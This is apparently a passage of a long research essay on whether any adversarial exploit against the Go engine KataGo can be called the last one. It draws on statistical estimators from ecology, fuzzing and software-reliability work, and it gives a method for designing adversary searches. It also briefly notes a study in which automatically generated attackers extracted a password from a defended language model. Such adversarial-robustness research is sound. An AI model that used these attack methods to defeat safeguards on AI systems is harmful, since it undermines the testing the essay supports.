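Applying the correction loosely to Go means separating two kinds of starting point. Adversaries that already used loops led to six finds and no new class, which gives a 1/8 chance that the next find from such a start is a new class. The other starting points led to four finds with two singletons, which gives a chance of 2/4. If the next researcher is equally likely to choose either kind, the overall chance is about 0.31. The correction is useful because the simple formula ignores how the next search will start.

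Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth test enters a rarely used branch and reaches about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f1/n rises from 0.04 to about 10, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. To fix this, they build on work by Ma and Chao and count the tests that contain at least one singleton. Three of the hundred tests do, so the estimate is 0.03.

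Someone could make the same mistake in Go by counting every variant that one training run produces as a separate find. A single lucky run could then make KataGo seem to have an enormous number of undiscovered weaknesses. Counting each run once would prevent this, but it would not help when every run ends in a different variant.

### An engine that changes between finds

The ten Go adversaries attacked six different networks, including the vision transformer, and no more than three were found against any one network. That is too few to estimate how many exploits any of the networks has, just as an ecologist who moved to another forest after every few insects could not estimate the number of species in any one forest.

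Pooling exploits found in different versions of the engine can bias the estimate in either direction. The estimate may be too high for the current engine because it includes weaknesses that repairs have since removed, or too low because it misses weaknesses that later training or repairs introduced, as the ban on early passing introduced the seki attack. Most of the loop weaknesses seem to have existed before the repairs, so the versions seem to share some weaknesses, but nobody has measured how many.

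Fuzzing researchers correct for this too, with the Reset estimator, which counts singletons only in the data collected since the search last changed. The equivalent for Go is to restart the count with each new network. The network of May 2024 then has one find, necessarily a singleton, so the Good–Turing estimate is 1.0. The transformer networks that KataGo began to use in 2026 have no published finds. Restarting the count removes the bias by discarding nearly all the data. The only way to remove the bias and still have enough data is to leave one network unchanged while researchers attack it many times.

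### Runs that stop or fail

Researchers usually stop training an adversary soon after it starts winning reliably. Such a run contributes only one exploit, even if the victim has others that the same run would have reached later. This makes the estimated total too low, and no formula can recover the missing exploits. To find them, researchers would have to continue the search while preventing the adversary from using the exploit it already has.

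Luck also affects which exploit a training run ends with. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, three adversaries did rather badly against the networks they had trained to beat. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries got stuck in poor strategies, because a later adversary, a9, beat the same networks even when the networks searched deeply. The weak results therefore had more to do with the training runs than with the strength of the networks.

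The Good–Turing estimate leaves out runs that find nothing, such as the failed one that started from KataGo's own weights. It gives the chance that the next exploit found belongs to a new class. The chance that the next run produces a new class is lower, because a run may find nothing. The residual discovery rate can correct for this if researchers report the compute they used on failed runs, which they have done only in part.

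Another bias arises when someone recalculates the estimate after every find and announces it when it looks low, which leads to overconfidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this with a bound on the chance of an unseen kind of failure that holds no matter when the tester stops. The bound requires independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so it could apply to a future series of attacks but not to the existing Go record.

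### Exploits hidden behind others

When an engine has one very easy weakness, most adversaries will find that one. Suppose that 98 per cent of successful runs end in an easy exploit and 1 per cent in each of two harder ones. There is an 82 per cent chance that ten successful runs will all find the easy exploit. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find will be new is then zero, which is close to the true value of 2 per cent. But once someone repairs the easy weakness, the next find is certain to be new, so the estimate is useless for the repaired engine.

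KataGo followed this pattern, since Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack only after they had blocked the pass attack. This is the most serious problem for anyone asking whether the latest exploit is the last, because that question is usually about the repaired engine.

Hidden faults may be less of a problem in ordinary software. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) considers faults that users can reach only through another part of the program. If only one user in a thousand gets past that part, at most one in a thousand can meet any of the faults behind it. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of reports can therefore still give an upper limit on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered fault, however many faults there are.

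This argument does not carry over to a repaired Go engine. The limit depends on how often users run into a weakness, but an adversary changes what it tries as it trains. After the pass attack stopped working, researchers put all their effort into looking for other attacks that might work.

### Exploits that almost nobody would find

Chao's reason for estimating only a minimum also applies to Go. Suppose the chance that the next find is new really is 0.2. If every undiscovered class accounts for at least 1 per cent of finds, there can be no more than 20 of them. If the least likely accounts for one find in a million, there could be 200,000. We can't tell from the record how rare the rarest class is, so the estimated total can be much too low, and we can't correct it without assuming something more about the rarest classes.

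Some exploits may have no chance of being found by the present method. Böhme points out that his estimates apply only to inputs that a particular fuzzer can generate from its starting files. The Go estimates likewise apply only to strategies that this kind of adversary can learn in training. For example, if no adversary would ever learn to build the strange capturing race in Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, another thousand runs would still leave it out of the estimate, though a person who studies the problem might find a way to use it.

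Such exploits matter to anyone who claims that no exploit of any kind remains. Someone who wants to know only whether repeating the same method will find more can ignore them.

### How well the estimates have predicted later finds

In software testing, unlike in Go, researchers can check a fuzzer's estimates by letting it run for days and comparing the estimates with what it later finds. In Böhme's example, the predicted share of program statements reached was within one percentage point of the later result in eight of eleven cases. But ten minutes into the search, the method predicted that the share would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 per cent in the next five minutes, when it actually rose to 83.3 per cent. Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer's adaptive sampling.

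Estimates of the total did worse in a larger study. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) tested seven estimators, including versions of Chao's, on five small programs that a fuzzer could explore completely. After an initial period, six of the seven came within 15 per cent of the correct total on average. They then ran 30 week-long searches of each of six real programs and counted the blocks of code the fuzzer reached.

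On the program jsoncpp, the fuzzer had reached an average of 1,095 blocks after three hours. All seven estimators put the total at 1,095, so the search appeared complete. After a day the fuzzer had reached 1,113 blocks, and all seven estimators now put the total at 1,113. By the end of the week it had reached 1,124. On ffmpeg, a video program, Chao's estimate after one day was 17,237 blocks, but the fuzzer had reached 22,555 by the end of the week. The researchers call these estimates false peaks, after the places on a mountain that climbers mistake for the summit.

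The estimators also failed early on when Liyanage and colleagues simulated searches in which the chance of reaching each block never changed, so adaptive bias was not the only cause. They became accurate to within 3 per cent only when the search was at least about a tenth as long as it needed to be to reach everything. Someone who doesn't know the total cannot tell whether a search has reached that stage.

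The estimates can also be too high. After a 15-minute search of the image program jasper, Chao's estimate was 11,213 blocks, but a week's search reached only 4,584. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, report that estimators of this kind often overestimate. The true total may therefore be smaller than Chao1's estimate, even though Chao1 is called a lower bound. They tried to improve the estimates by fitting six mathematical distributions to the pattern of discoveries, but a closer fit did not produce better estimates.

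Predictions of the next find have been more accurate than estimates of the total. Lee and Böhme tested their correction for dependence on eight real programs, with the fuzzer's adaptive features switched off. They checked each estimate against a further series of tests, as many as the fuzzer had already run. One day-long run on Freetype2, a font-drawing library, produced 425 singletons, which came from only 59 of its tests. In the next series of tests, 58 reached something new. The corrected estimate was almost exactly right, while the simple one was about seven times too high.

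Across the programs, the corrected estimate's median error was a fifth of the simple estimate's. For the chance of finding an actual bug, its error was 10 to 100 times smaller than the simple estimate's. The improvement varied widely between programs. The corrected estimate's error was 2 per cent of the simple one's on the database program Sqlite3, but 95 per cent on the image library Libpng. On Libpcap, which captures network traffic, even the corrected estimate was off by an average of 4.7 times the true value.

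Lee and Böhme also tested fuzzers that adapt as they search, which are closer to the Go experiments. Adding their correction to the Mean Local method reduced the error by up to a factor of ten. Fuzzers run thousands of tests per second, so Lee and Böhme had far more data than anyone has on Go exploits.

An estimate can be checked without knowing the true total by grouping the same data differently and estimating again. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake et al., 2025) proposes comparing estimates based on, for example, 15-minute and 60-minute periods, since a reliable method should give similar totals for both. The Go record can be regrouped by treating each of the six networks as one period. Loops then appear in all six and the pass and gift attacks in one each, which gives an estimate of 3.8 classes instead of 3.9. The estimate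 passes this test only because loops dominate the record under either grouping, and it would also pass if KataGo had many classes that no adversary had reached.

The Go finds can also serve as a very small test of prediction. By mid-2023 there were three: the pass attack, the original cyclic attack and its retrained version. Good–Turing gave a one-in-three chance that the next find would be a new class, and one of the next seven, the gift attack, was. Chao1 estimated exactly two classes in total, both already found, so it did not predict this third class.

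## How much fruitless search would justify calling an exploit the last

The species formulas are based on the exploits a search has found. Someone who repairs the latest exploit and then searches without success has no new exploits to count and can only report the effort spent. The sceptic's wager, with odds of 1:1000 over 50 researcher-years, gives a target for judging that effort.

### The rule of three

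Suppose that searchers find new exploit classes at random, at a constant average rate of r per researcher-year. The chance that they find nothing in T years is e^(−rT). If r is high enough to push this chance below 5 per cent, a fruitless search would have been a surprise. The highest rate that avoids the surprise satisfies e^(−rT) = 0.05, so

r = 2.996 / T, or about 3/T

Under the *rule of three*, if none of n patients has had a certain complication, and n is above 30, the upper 95 per cent limit on the risk is 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

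To keep the chance of a discovery in the next 50 researcher-years down to 0.1 per cent, the discovery rate must be no more than about 2 × 10^−5 per researcher-year. Setting the upper limit, 3/T, equal to this rate gives T = 150,000 fruitless researcher-years, or 150 years of full-time work by a thousand people. After only 50 fruitless researcher-years, the upper limit is 0.06 per researcher-year, and at that rate the chance of finding a new class in the next 50 researcher-years would be 95 per cent.

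For a risk of 0.1 per cent, the fruitless search must be about 3,000 times as long as the period the claim covers. For a risk of 10 per cent, it must be about 28 times as long. These ratios are the same whether people measure both the search and the period in years or in GPU-days.

### Starting from ignorance

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of finds but does not give the probability of a find. Calculating that probability requires Bayes' theorem and a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the search. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) presents this calculation for a program that has run for some time without failing.

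They begin with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. After T fruitless years, each rate loses plausibility in proportion to e^(−rT), and rescaling the result so that it totals 1 gives the density T·e^(−rT). The chance of finding nothing in the next m years is the average of e^(−rm) over this density:

∫ e^(−rm) · T·e^(−rT) dr = T / (T + m)

Any fruitless search therefore leaves an even chance that another search of the same length will also fail. For a 99.9 per cent chance of finding nothing in a further m = 50 years, the fruitless search must already have lasted T = 49,950 years, about a third of what the rule of three requires.

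A flat prior is only one way to express ignorance. With the wider family that Littlewood and Strigini use, the chance of finding nothing is

((b + T) / (b + T + m))^a

Here b works like b years of fruitless search already done, and a smaller a puts more of the prior's weight on rates near zero. The flat prior has a = 1 and b = 0. If b stays at zero, the required search falls to about 25,000 years when a is 0.5 and about 5,000 years when a is 0.1.

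Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe the same difficulty in medicine. In their example, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for X-rays. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the risk. Priors that supposedly express ignorance give equivalent limits from almost zero to 1.8 per cent. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients, and a prior based on that experience gives a limit of 0.11 per cent. Winkler and colleagues conclude that when no events have been observed, people should put what they know into the prior.

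But a strong prior can determine the conclusion almost by itself. Someone who starts with a = 1 and b = 49,900 puts the chance of a find in the next 50 years at 0.1001 per cent before any search. Fifty fruitless years lower it to 0.1000 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example, in which a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing and an engineer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million more. Under one of the priors that allow this conclusion, that chance was already 46 per cent before the test began.

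### The chance that none remain

None of these priors gives any weight to a rate of exactly zero, so using any of them means assuming that another exploit class exists and can be found. Calling an exploit the last means claiming that the rate is zero, so the prior should give that possibility some weight.

Let p0 be the prior probability that no exploit class remains. If one does remain, suppose that searchers find it at a known rate λ. A fruitless search is certain if nothing remains and has probability e^(−λT) otherwise, so after T fruitless years the probability that none remain is

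p0 / (p0 + (1 − p0)·e^(−λT))

With p0 = 0.1, λ = 0.2 a year and T = 50, the probability that no other class exists is about 99.96 per cent. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that another class existed would need about 46 years of fruitless search to lower that probability to 0.1 per cent, compared with 150,000 years under the rule of three.

The improvement comes almost entirely from the assumption about λ. The table gives the probability that none remain after 50 fruitless years.

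| Prior chance that none remain | λ = 0.2 a year | λ = 0.02 a year | λ = 0.002 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 73% | 52% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 23% | 11% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

If λ is 0.2, even someone who was 99 per cent sure that another exploit existed has to change their mind, but if λ is 0.002, hardly anyone does. The optimist and the sceptic could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether an exploit is the last, because they might assume different values for λ and p0.

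We can get a rough value for p0 from the Go record. Researchers attacked five repaired versions of KataGo and found a working exploit against each one: the version with the ban on early passing, the networks of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, and the version produced by the nine rounds. Someone who starts with no opinion about how often a repair removes the last exploit, and then sees five repairs fail to, should give the next repair a (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14 per cent, chance of succeeding. This is not a measurement, because the five versions are closely related and some of the exploits were only new loops, but it makes 10 per cent a reasonable starting point.

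In software testing, λ corresponds to *testability*, the chance that a test reveals a fault if the program has one. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini relate testability to the trust that successful testing can justify. For Go, one could assume that the next class is about as hard to find as the loop and the gift attack, which took 2,223 and 1,701 GPU-days, so that λ is about one per 2,000 GPU-days. With p0 = 0.1, bringing the probability of another class down to 0.1 per cent would then take roughly 18,000 fruitless GPU-days, not much more than the 13,000 that researchers have already used on KataGo.

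This estimate is probably too optimistic, because searchers tend to find the easiest exploits first. If the next class is ten times harder to find than the last two, the required search grows to 180,000 GPU-days.

### The worst value of λ

If nobody can justify a value for λ, a cautious person can use whichever value gives the worst result. This is *conservative Bayesian inference*, which researchers developed for safety-critical software. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply it to a program that may have no faults. The assessor has to state only the probability that the program has none.

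A later find is most likely when any remaining exploit is just hard enough to have escaped so far. If it were very easy to find, a short fruitless search would nearly rule it out. If it were almost impossible to find, the next search would not find it either. With p0 = 0.1 and 50 fruitless years, the λ that makes a later find most likely is about 0.029 a year, which gives a 52 per cent chance of a find in the next 50 years.

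Reducing this worst-case chance to 0.1 per cent takes about 55,000 fruitless years, slightly more than the flat prior requires, even though this prior allows for the possibility that nothing remains. The requirement falls to about 14,000 years if p0 is 0.5, and to just under 2,000 if p0 is 0.9. To justify the wager's odds after 50 years of searching, we therefore need good reason to believe that λ is not small, as well as an open mind about whether the exploit is the last. Strigini and Povyakalo write that a lower limit on λ usually cannot be demonstrated for software.

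Pessimism can backfire under this method. A person who expects KataGo to be full of easily found exploits assumes a high λ, and so must become very confident that none remain after a short search finds nothing. Winkler and colleagues describe a real case from medicine in which caution had a similar effect. A newborn girl tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives. A "cautious" false-positive rate from the rule of three made the disorder seem less likely, putting her chance of having it at 1.8 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent under their own best estimate of the rate.

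For this reason, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. They let an assessor divide the possible failure rates into ranges and assign each a probability. They then calculate the lowest chance of future success consistent with those beliefs and the test results. A different claim about the same program can have a different worst case.

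A longer fruitless search for exploits in a Go engine raises the worst-case probability that we will find nothing in the next 50 years. The worst-case probability that no exploit exists stays at p0 however long the search lasts, because λ could be very close to zero. A fruitless search therefore can't support the claim that an exploit was the last unless we have some lower limit on λ.

### Doubts about the search itself

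The formulas also assume that each year of searching has an independent chance of success. Suppose instead that any remaining exploit has a one-in-ten chance of being a kind the search method can never find. With p0 = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and T = 50, the probability that none remain falls from 99.96 to 53 per cent, and a longer search by the same method would not raise it. The chance that this method finds something in the next 50 years is only about 0.02 per cent. Somebody could therefore safely offer the wager's odds on that method while being almost evenly divided on whether the exploit was the last.

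Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, also found that assuming independent tests can make the results extremely optimistic when they assessed a safety system for a nuclear power plant. A program may be very likely to pass a long series of related tests even though its failure rate is unacceptably high. They instead build the assessor's doubt about independence into the calculation.

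Any other doubt about the argument limits the odds in the same way. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability. If someone is 99 per cent sure that the reasoning behind a "last exploit" claim is sound, and doesn't know how likely a discovery is if it isn't, the worst-case chance of a discovery is at least 1 per cent. Odds of 1:1000 require more than 99.9 per cent confidence in the whole argument, including the definition of a class, the competence of the searchers and the code that ran the games.

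Engineers of life-critical software have faced numbers like these for decades. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini also conclude that quantifying such reliability is infeasible, and argue that better statistics cannot help because there is too little evidence.

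In slides for a June 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) describes how writing out the probabilities can show that one claim is outlandish while a more modest one could be proved with some further evidence. Under the flat prior, a 90 per cent chance that the next 10,000 GPU-days find no new class requires 90,000 fruitless GPU-days. That is about seven times the computation researchers have used to attack KataGo, so the search would be expensive but possible.

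### If discoveries become rarer

A constant rate poorly describes a search in which developers repair each exploit as it appears. *Reliability-growth models* describe how failures become rarer as people find and remove their causes. Two well-known models rest on opposite assumptions about whether the causes run out.

In the model that Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published in 1972, a program starts with N faults, all equally easy to find. After i repairs, searchers find the next fault at the rate φ(N − i), where φ is the rate for a single fault. The rate drops by the same amount with every repair and reaches zero after the Nth. In John Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto's model of 1984, each repair instead reduces the rate by roughly the same proportion, so the rate never reaches zero. The expected numbers of faults found after effort T are

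Jelinski–Moranda: N(1 − e^(−φT))

Musa–Okumoto: A·ln(1 + cT)

where A and c are constants. The first expression levels off at N, and the second grows without limit, although ever more slowly.

Both models fit a short record. The table compares a Jelinski–Moranda model (N = 4, φ = 0.35) with a Musa–Okumoto model (A = 2.6, c = 0.58), using an arbitrary unit of effort.

| Effort | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
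|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected finds, Jelinski–Moranda | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Expected finds, Musa–Okumoto | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.6 |

After three units of effort, the two models match on past finds but differ on how many faults remain. One predicts about 1.4 more, and the other predicts that faults will keep turning up for as long as anybody looks. Even after ten units, their predictions differ by only about one find, which could easily be due to luck.

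The Go record consists of three exploits. The pass attack came first and took 20 GPU-days, the loop took another 2,223, and the gift attack took another 2,856, including the compute for a retrained cyclic adversary that came between the loop and the gift attack. If later runs are ignored, the Jelinski–Moranda model fits these intervals best with N = 3, which would make the gift attack the last. But the intervals are still half as likely under an endless supply of exploits found at a constant rate, so they are no real evidence against an endless supply. If the pass attack is left out because it fails against search, the best fit is N = 5, and the record is less than 2 per cent more likely under that value than under an endless supply.

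Knowing that the number of classes is finite would help a little. Suppose that an engine starts with N classes, each with its own constant discovery rate, and that developers completely remove each one when someone finds it. A class with rate λ is still undiscovered after T years with probability e^(−λT), so it adds λ·e^(−λT) to the expected future rate. This is greatest when λ = 1/T, and the total can therefore be no more than

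N / (e·T)

where e is about 2.718. To keep the expected number of finds in the next 50 years below 0.001, T must be about 18,400 years for each class the engine had at the start. The sceptic was right that finiteness gives little assurance. Even an engine known to have started with a single weakness would need 18,400 years of searching, unless people also knew something about how hard that weakness was to find.

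### What happens in real software

Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. By the 40th failure, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. The program was still improving, but each improvement took proportionally more testing. They explain that the faults that cause failures most often are found and fixed first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time.

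Butler and Finelli extended such a trend to the reliability standard for aircraft. In one small program, removing six bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, and on the fitted line each removal divided that chance by about four. Developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years to appear. In five other programs from the same experiment, the fitted number of bugs ranged from 9 to 58. So the first few bugs found don't predict how many more there will be, even when a trend fits them well.

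Security researchers have asked whether mature programs run out of vulnerabilities. Eric Rescorla examined public vulnerability records in 2005 and found no clear sign that discoveries became rarer as programs aged. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found such a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit its code for security. Of the vulnerabilities reported during the seven and a half years they studied, 62 per cent had been there from the start. People reported these old vulnerabilities less often as time passed, but half of them remained in the code for at least 2.6 years.

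In 2020, Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how many more machines a fuzzer needs to find more bugs, using fuzzing campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But for the number of new bugs found in a fixed time to grow linearly, the number of machines must grow exponentially. This resembles the Musa–Okumoto pattern, in which discoveries become rarer but never stop.

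If Go exploits behave like this, we should expect a long gap after the latest find whether or not others remain. The Go record doesn't yet show that new exploits are taking more effort to find. Repairs can also add faults, as KataGo's ban on early passing did. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

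### Scoring the wager

The optimist never accepted the odds, but we can score them against later events. Tseng and colleagues published the gift attack in June 2024, eleven months after the exchange.

There is a good case for counting it, because it is a new class of exploit that reliably beat a superhuman KataGo and took much less effort than the wager allowed. Even ten people working on nothing else from the day of the exchange would have spent about nine researcher-years.

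The main objections are that the gift attack weakens against deeper search and depends on one version of superko. Someone who had bet on KataGo at tournament strength could fairly say that no new class of attack has beaten it at that strength. The team's head start is a weaker objection, because the wager was about what a further 50 years would find, and anyone taking it in 2023 would have known that the team already had the code, the earlier adversaries and years of experience with such attacks. Another objection is that the attack beat a network that did not exist at the time of the bet, although older networks seem to share the mistake behind it.

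On balance, the sceptic wins the wager, because it did not specify a number of visits and a new way to reliably beat a superhuman engine is a new vulnerability in the ordinary sense. If new variants also count, the sceptic wins clearly, since new loops kept beating the repaired networks. Only a bet restricted to new classes of vulnerability at high visits is still undecided, because there is no sign that anyone has spent the 50 years of search.

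Finding one exploit is strong evidence against the view of an optimist who put the odds of the search succeeding at 1:1000. An observer who gave the search an even chance assigned that outcome about 500 times the probability the optimist did. The discovery should therefore multiply the odds of the observer's view relative to the optimist's by about 500, whatever those odds were before.

The find also changes the forecast for a second wager on the same terms. Under the flat prior, after one find in T years, the chance of finding nothing in the next m years is (T/(T + m))², or about 2 per cent for T = 9 and m = 50. This pessimistically assumes that repairing the gift attack leaves the rate of discovery unchanged. But the repair would have to reduce that rate by a factor of thousands to make 1:1000 a sensible offer.

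### GPU-days and researcher-years

The nine researcher-years are a guess, because the published papers measure effort in computation. Wang and colleagues later refined their compute estimates, but neither team reports hours of work. The roughly 13,000 GPU-days, or about 36 GPU-years, can't be compared with the wager's 50 years, because how long a researcher takes to use that much computation depends on how many GPUs are running. It would take four and a half years with eight GPUs in constant use, and about four months with a hundred.

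The exchange rate between computation and human work also changes with time. Faster processors do the same training in fewer days, and a team that already has working code needs fewer hours to start each run. More importantly, computation can complete a run once somebody has chosen the victim, the curriculum and the starting snapshot, but people notice when a run has gone wrong and decide where the next one should start. A hundred more copies of one run may therefore add 100,000 GPU-days of search but very little chance of finding a new class of exploit.

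*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a review of the problem after 20 years, argues that cheap computers have made very long software test campaigns possible. The main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging answers can be trusted. By the rule of three, a fruitless search of a million GPU-days would put the chance of finding an exploit in the next 300 or so GPU-days at no more than about 1 in 1000. That bound would hold only for searches of the same kind, and a researcher with a new idea could quickly make it irrelevant.

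## How to search so that finding nothing is informative

A fruitless search supports a "last exploit" claim only if it would probably have found another exploit if one existed. That probability is the search's *power*. The required lengths of fruitless search depended heavily on an assumed discovery rate, but a team that measures its search's power can replace part of that assumption with evidence.

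### Empty results that misled

The researchers who found the cyclic attack nearly cancelled the run that produced it, which had made little progress for what Tseng and colleagues describe as a few hundred GPU-days. If they had cancelled it, they could truthfully have reported that a long attack had failed, and readers might have concluded that the pass attack was the last exploit.

In the nine rounds of attack and defence, none of the runs for adversaries a5, a6 and a8 got past victims with 32 visits a move. Seen alone, these runs could have misled people in the same way, since the engine would have appeared secure, but a9 later beat the same victims. Tseng and colleagues accept that a successful attack on those victims may take longer to find, but they think it equally plausible that the three runs got stuck.

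A poor training schedule can also make an engine look secure. Adversary a4 won only 3 per cent of its games when its schedule moved it on to the finished victim at 64 visits. The team sent it back to train longer against an earlier version of the victim, and it then won 5 per cent. It made better progress once the team let it start against the finished victim at 4 visits. They suspect they could have skipped the earlier version and saved 420 GPU-days.

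KataGo's three years of public use without a known exploit were misleading for a different reason. Most users wanted a sparring partner or an analysis of ordinary games, in which large loops are rare. Their experience was good evidence that KataGo played well, but they did very little searching for exploits.

### Fixing the claim in advance

A team testing a "last exploit" claim should choose one network and keep it, its settings, its visits and the rules fixed throughout the search. An older network is easier to attack, since the newest may require new software, but a claim about it is less useful because people care about the newest. The continuous adversary trained against 17 successive KataGo networks between August and December 2023, so if it had failed, that would have been weak evidence about any one of them.

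Researchers make a similar compromise on the number of visits. Training against a victim with many visits takes a lot of compute, so they usually train against fewer and hope that the attack still works against more. This worked for a9 but not for the atari adversary, although both trained against at most 512 visits. A team that wants to make a claim about 4,096 visits should therefore train some adversaries against a victim with that many.

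Searching on smaller boards would also save compute. Tseng and colleagues advise going no smaller than 13 × 13, but the atari adversary's attack worked only on boards of 15 × 15 or larger, so finding nothing on 13 × 13 would not have ruled it out.

Win rates should come from separate test games at the frozen settings. In the attack on the vision-transformer engine, the adversary's win rate was about 14 percentage points higher in training than in testing, until the team brought the victim's training settings closer to the test settings.

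The team then writes down what will count as a find. For example, the team could require an adversary to win at least half of 400 test games against the engine, and also to lose to amateurs, since those losses would show that it is not just a stronger Go player. To decide whether a find belongs to a new class, two strong players could sort the games by the kind of mistake the victim makes, without knowing which run produced each game.

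The stopping rule matters just as much. Tseng and colleagues had no consistent rule for their attack runs, as the first eight show.

| Adversary | GPU-days | Most victim visits in training | Why the run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 238 | 1,024 | High visits made training slow |
| a2 | 439 | 1,024 | High visits made training slow |
| a3 | 273 | 256 | Won 75% of training games at 256 visits |
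| a4 | 1,195 | 256 | Slow progress |
| a5 | 862 | 32 | Slow progress |
| a6 | 304 | 16 | Rough limit on training steps |
| a7 | 491 | 64 | Limit on training steps, extended once |
| a8 | 308 | 16 | Rough limit on training steps |

The team had planned to stop a7 after 200 million training steps. Its win rate began to rise faster at 190 million, so they let it continue to 372 million. If the rise had come slightly later, they would probably have missed it.

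A team weakens its claim to have found nothing if it cuts short runs that look hopeless and counts them as full attempts. Extending a promising run does not weaken the claim, because it gives the search another chance to succeed. A simple rule is to set a minimum amount of compute that every run must receive, and to let the team extend any run beyond it. The original cyclic adversary needed about 750 GPU-days before it won most of its games at 4,096 visits, so a minimum of 1,500 GPU-days would leave some margin.

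### Choosing where each run starts

Wang and colleagues started from random weights partly to encourage exploration, and the starting point seems to affect what a run finds. Against the repaired June 2022 network, the run from random weights found the cyclic attack, while a run from an early KataGo network found the seki attack.

Starting from an existing adversary usually takes less compute, but it tends to produce variants of the same attack and may not produce a stronger one. Tseng and colleagues expected the stall adversary, which started from the finished cyclic attack, to be more potent than the atari adversary, which started from an early snapshot. The stall adversary took much less compute to train, but it failed at high visits in much the same way as the atari adversary.

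Most of the compute for a claim about new classes should therefore go to runs that start from different random weights. Several runs from one snapshot are not fully independent, because an adversary can keep some of the style it started with. The atari adversary's play, for example, still resembled its snapshot's. A few runs from known exploits are also worth adding, since they take little compute and test whether the repair still works.

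The team also needs to stop its adversaries from converging on a known exploit. When Tseng and colleagues trained against victims with fewer than 100 visits, they turned on the ban on early passing so that the adversary would not rediscover the pass attack. Changing the scoring can also work. Counting the gift adversary's drawn-out games as losses cut the share of such games from 59 to 22 per cent, and a heavier penalty eliminated them.

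A team could discourage loops in the same way, by having a program detect when the adversary captures a ring of stones and score that game as a loss for the adversary. The adversary might then learn to use shapes that the detector misses, so somebody would have to check its games. Some runs should omit the penalty, because it could hide a new exploit that happens to involve a ring.

### Searching for many exploits at once

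Victim-play usually ends with one exploit per run. A reader in the July 2023 discussion considered this a weakness and thought a search should produce a list of distinct exploits. *Quality-diversity search* is designed to do this. It keeps an archive of distinct solutions, and a new solution competes only with the one most like it. A mediocre but unusual exploit can therefore stay in the archive even if a loop attack wins far more games.

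*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes one such method, MADRID, which looks for weaknesses in TiZero, a program trained to play a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and stores situations by the cell the ball is in. It repeatedly makes a small change to a stored situation and measures how much better a reference program does there than TiZero. If the gap is larger than the one recorded for that cell and reference program, the new situation replaces the one stored there. The search found various weaknesses, including one involving the offside rule.

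A Go version of MADRID could sort positions by the size of the threatened group, whether that group forms a ring, and whether a ko is involved. But MADRID sets up its situations directly instead of reaching them through play, so a Go version would find misjudged positions rather than exploits.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) searches instead for whole strategies, which a language model writes as computer programs. In the quality-diversity version, the model is given some existing strategies and their results, and proposes a different one. If the model judges the proposal new, it goes into the archive. Otherwise, it competes with the most similar stored strategy, and the better one stays. Nobody has to decide beforehand how the strategies may differ, which is useful when looking for a kind of exploit no one has imagined.

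They tested the approach on a pursuit game and on a game in which an attacker tries to extract a password from a language model. In the password game, the attackers broke through six increasingly strong levels of defence.

Neither method has a published test on Go, probably mainly because the victim is so strong. Wang and colleagues tried several simple scripted attacks, and none worked well against the repaired KataGo, although one called Edge, playing White, won almost half its games against the unrepaired engine. A neural adversary can do better but takes far more compute. The later loop attacks each took at least 211 GPU-days, and at that rate an archive of 50 adversaries would need more than 10,000.

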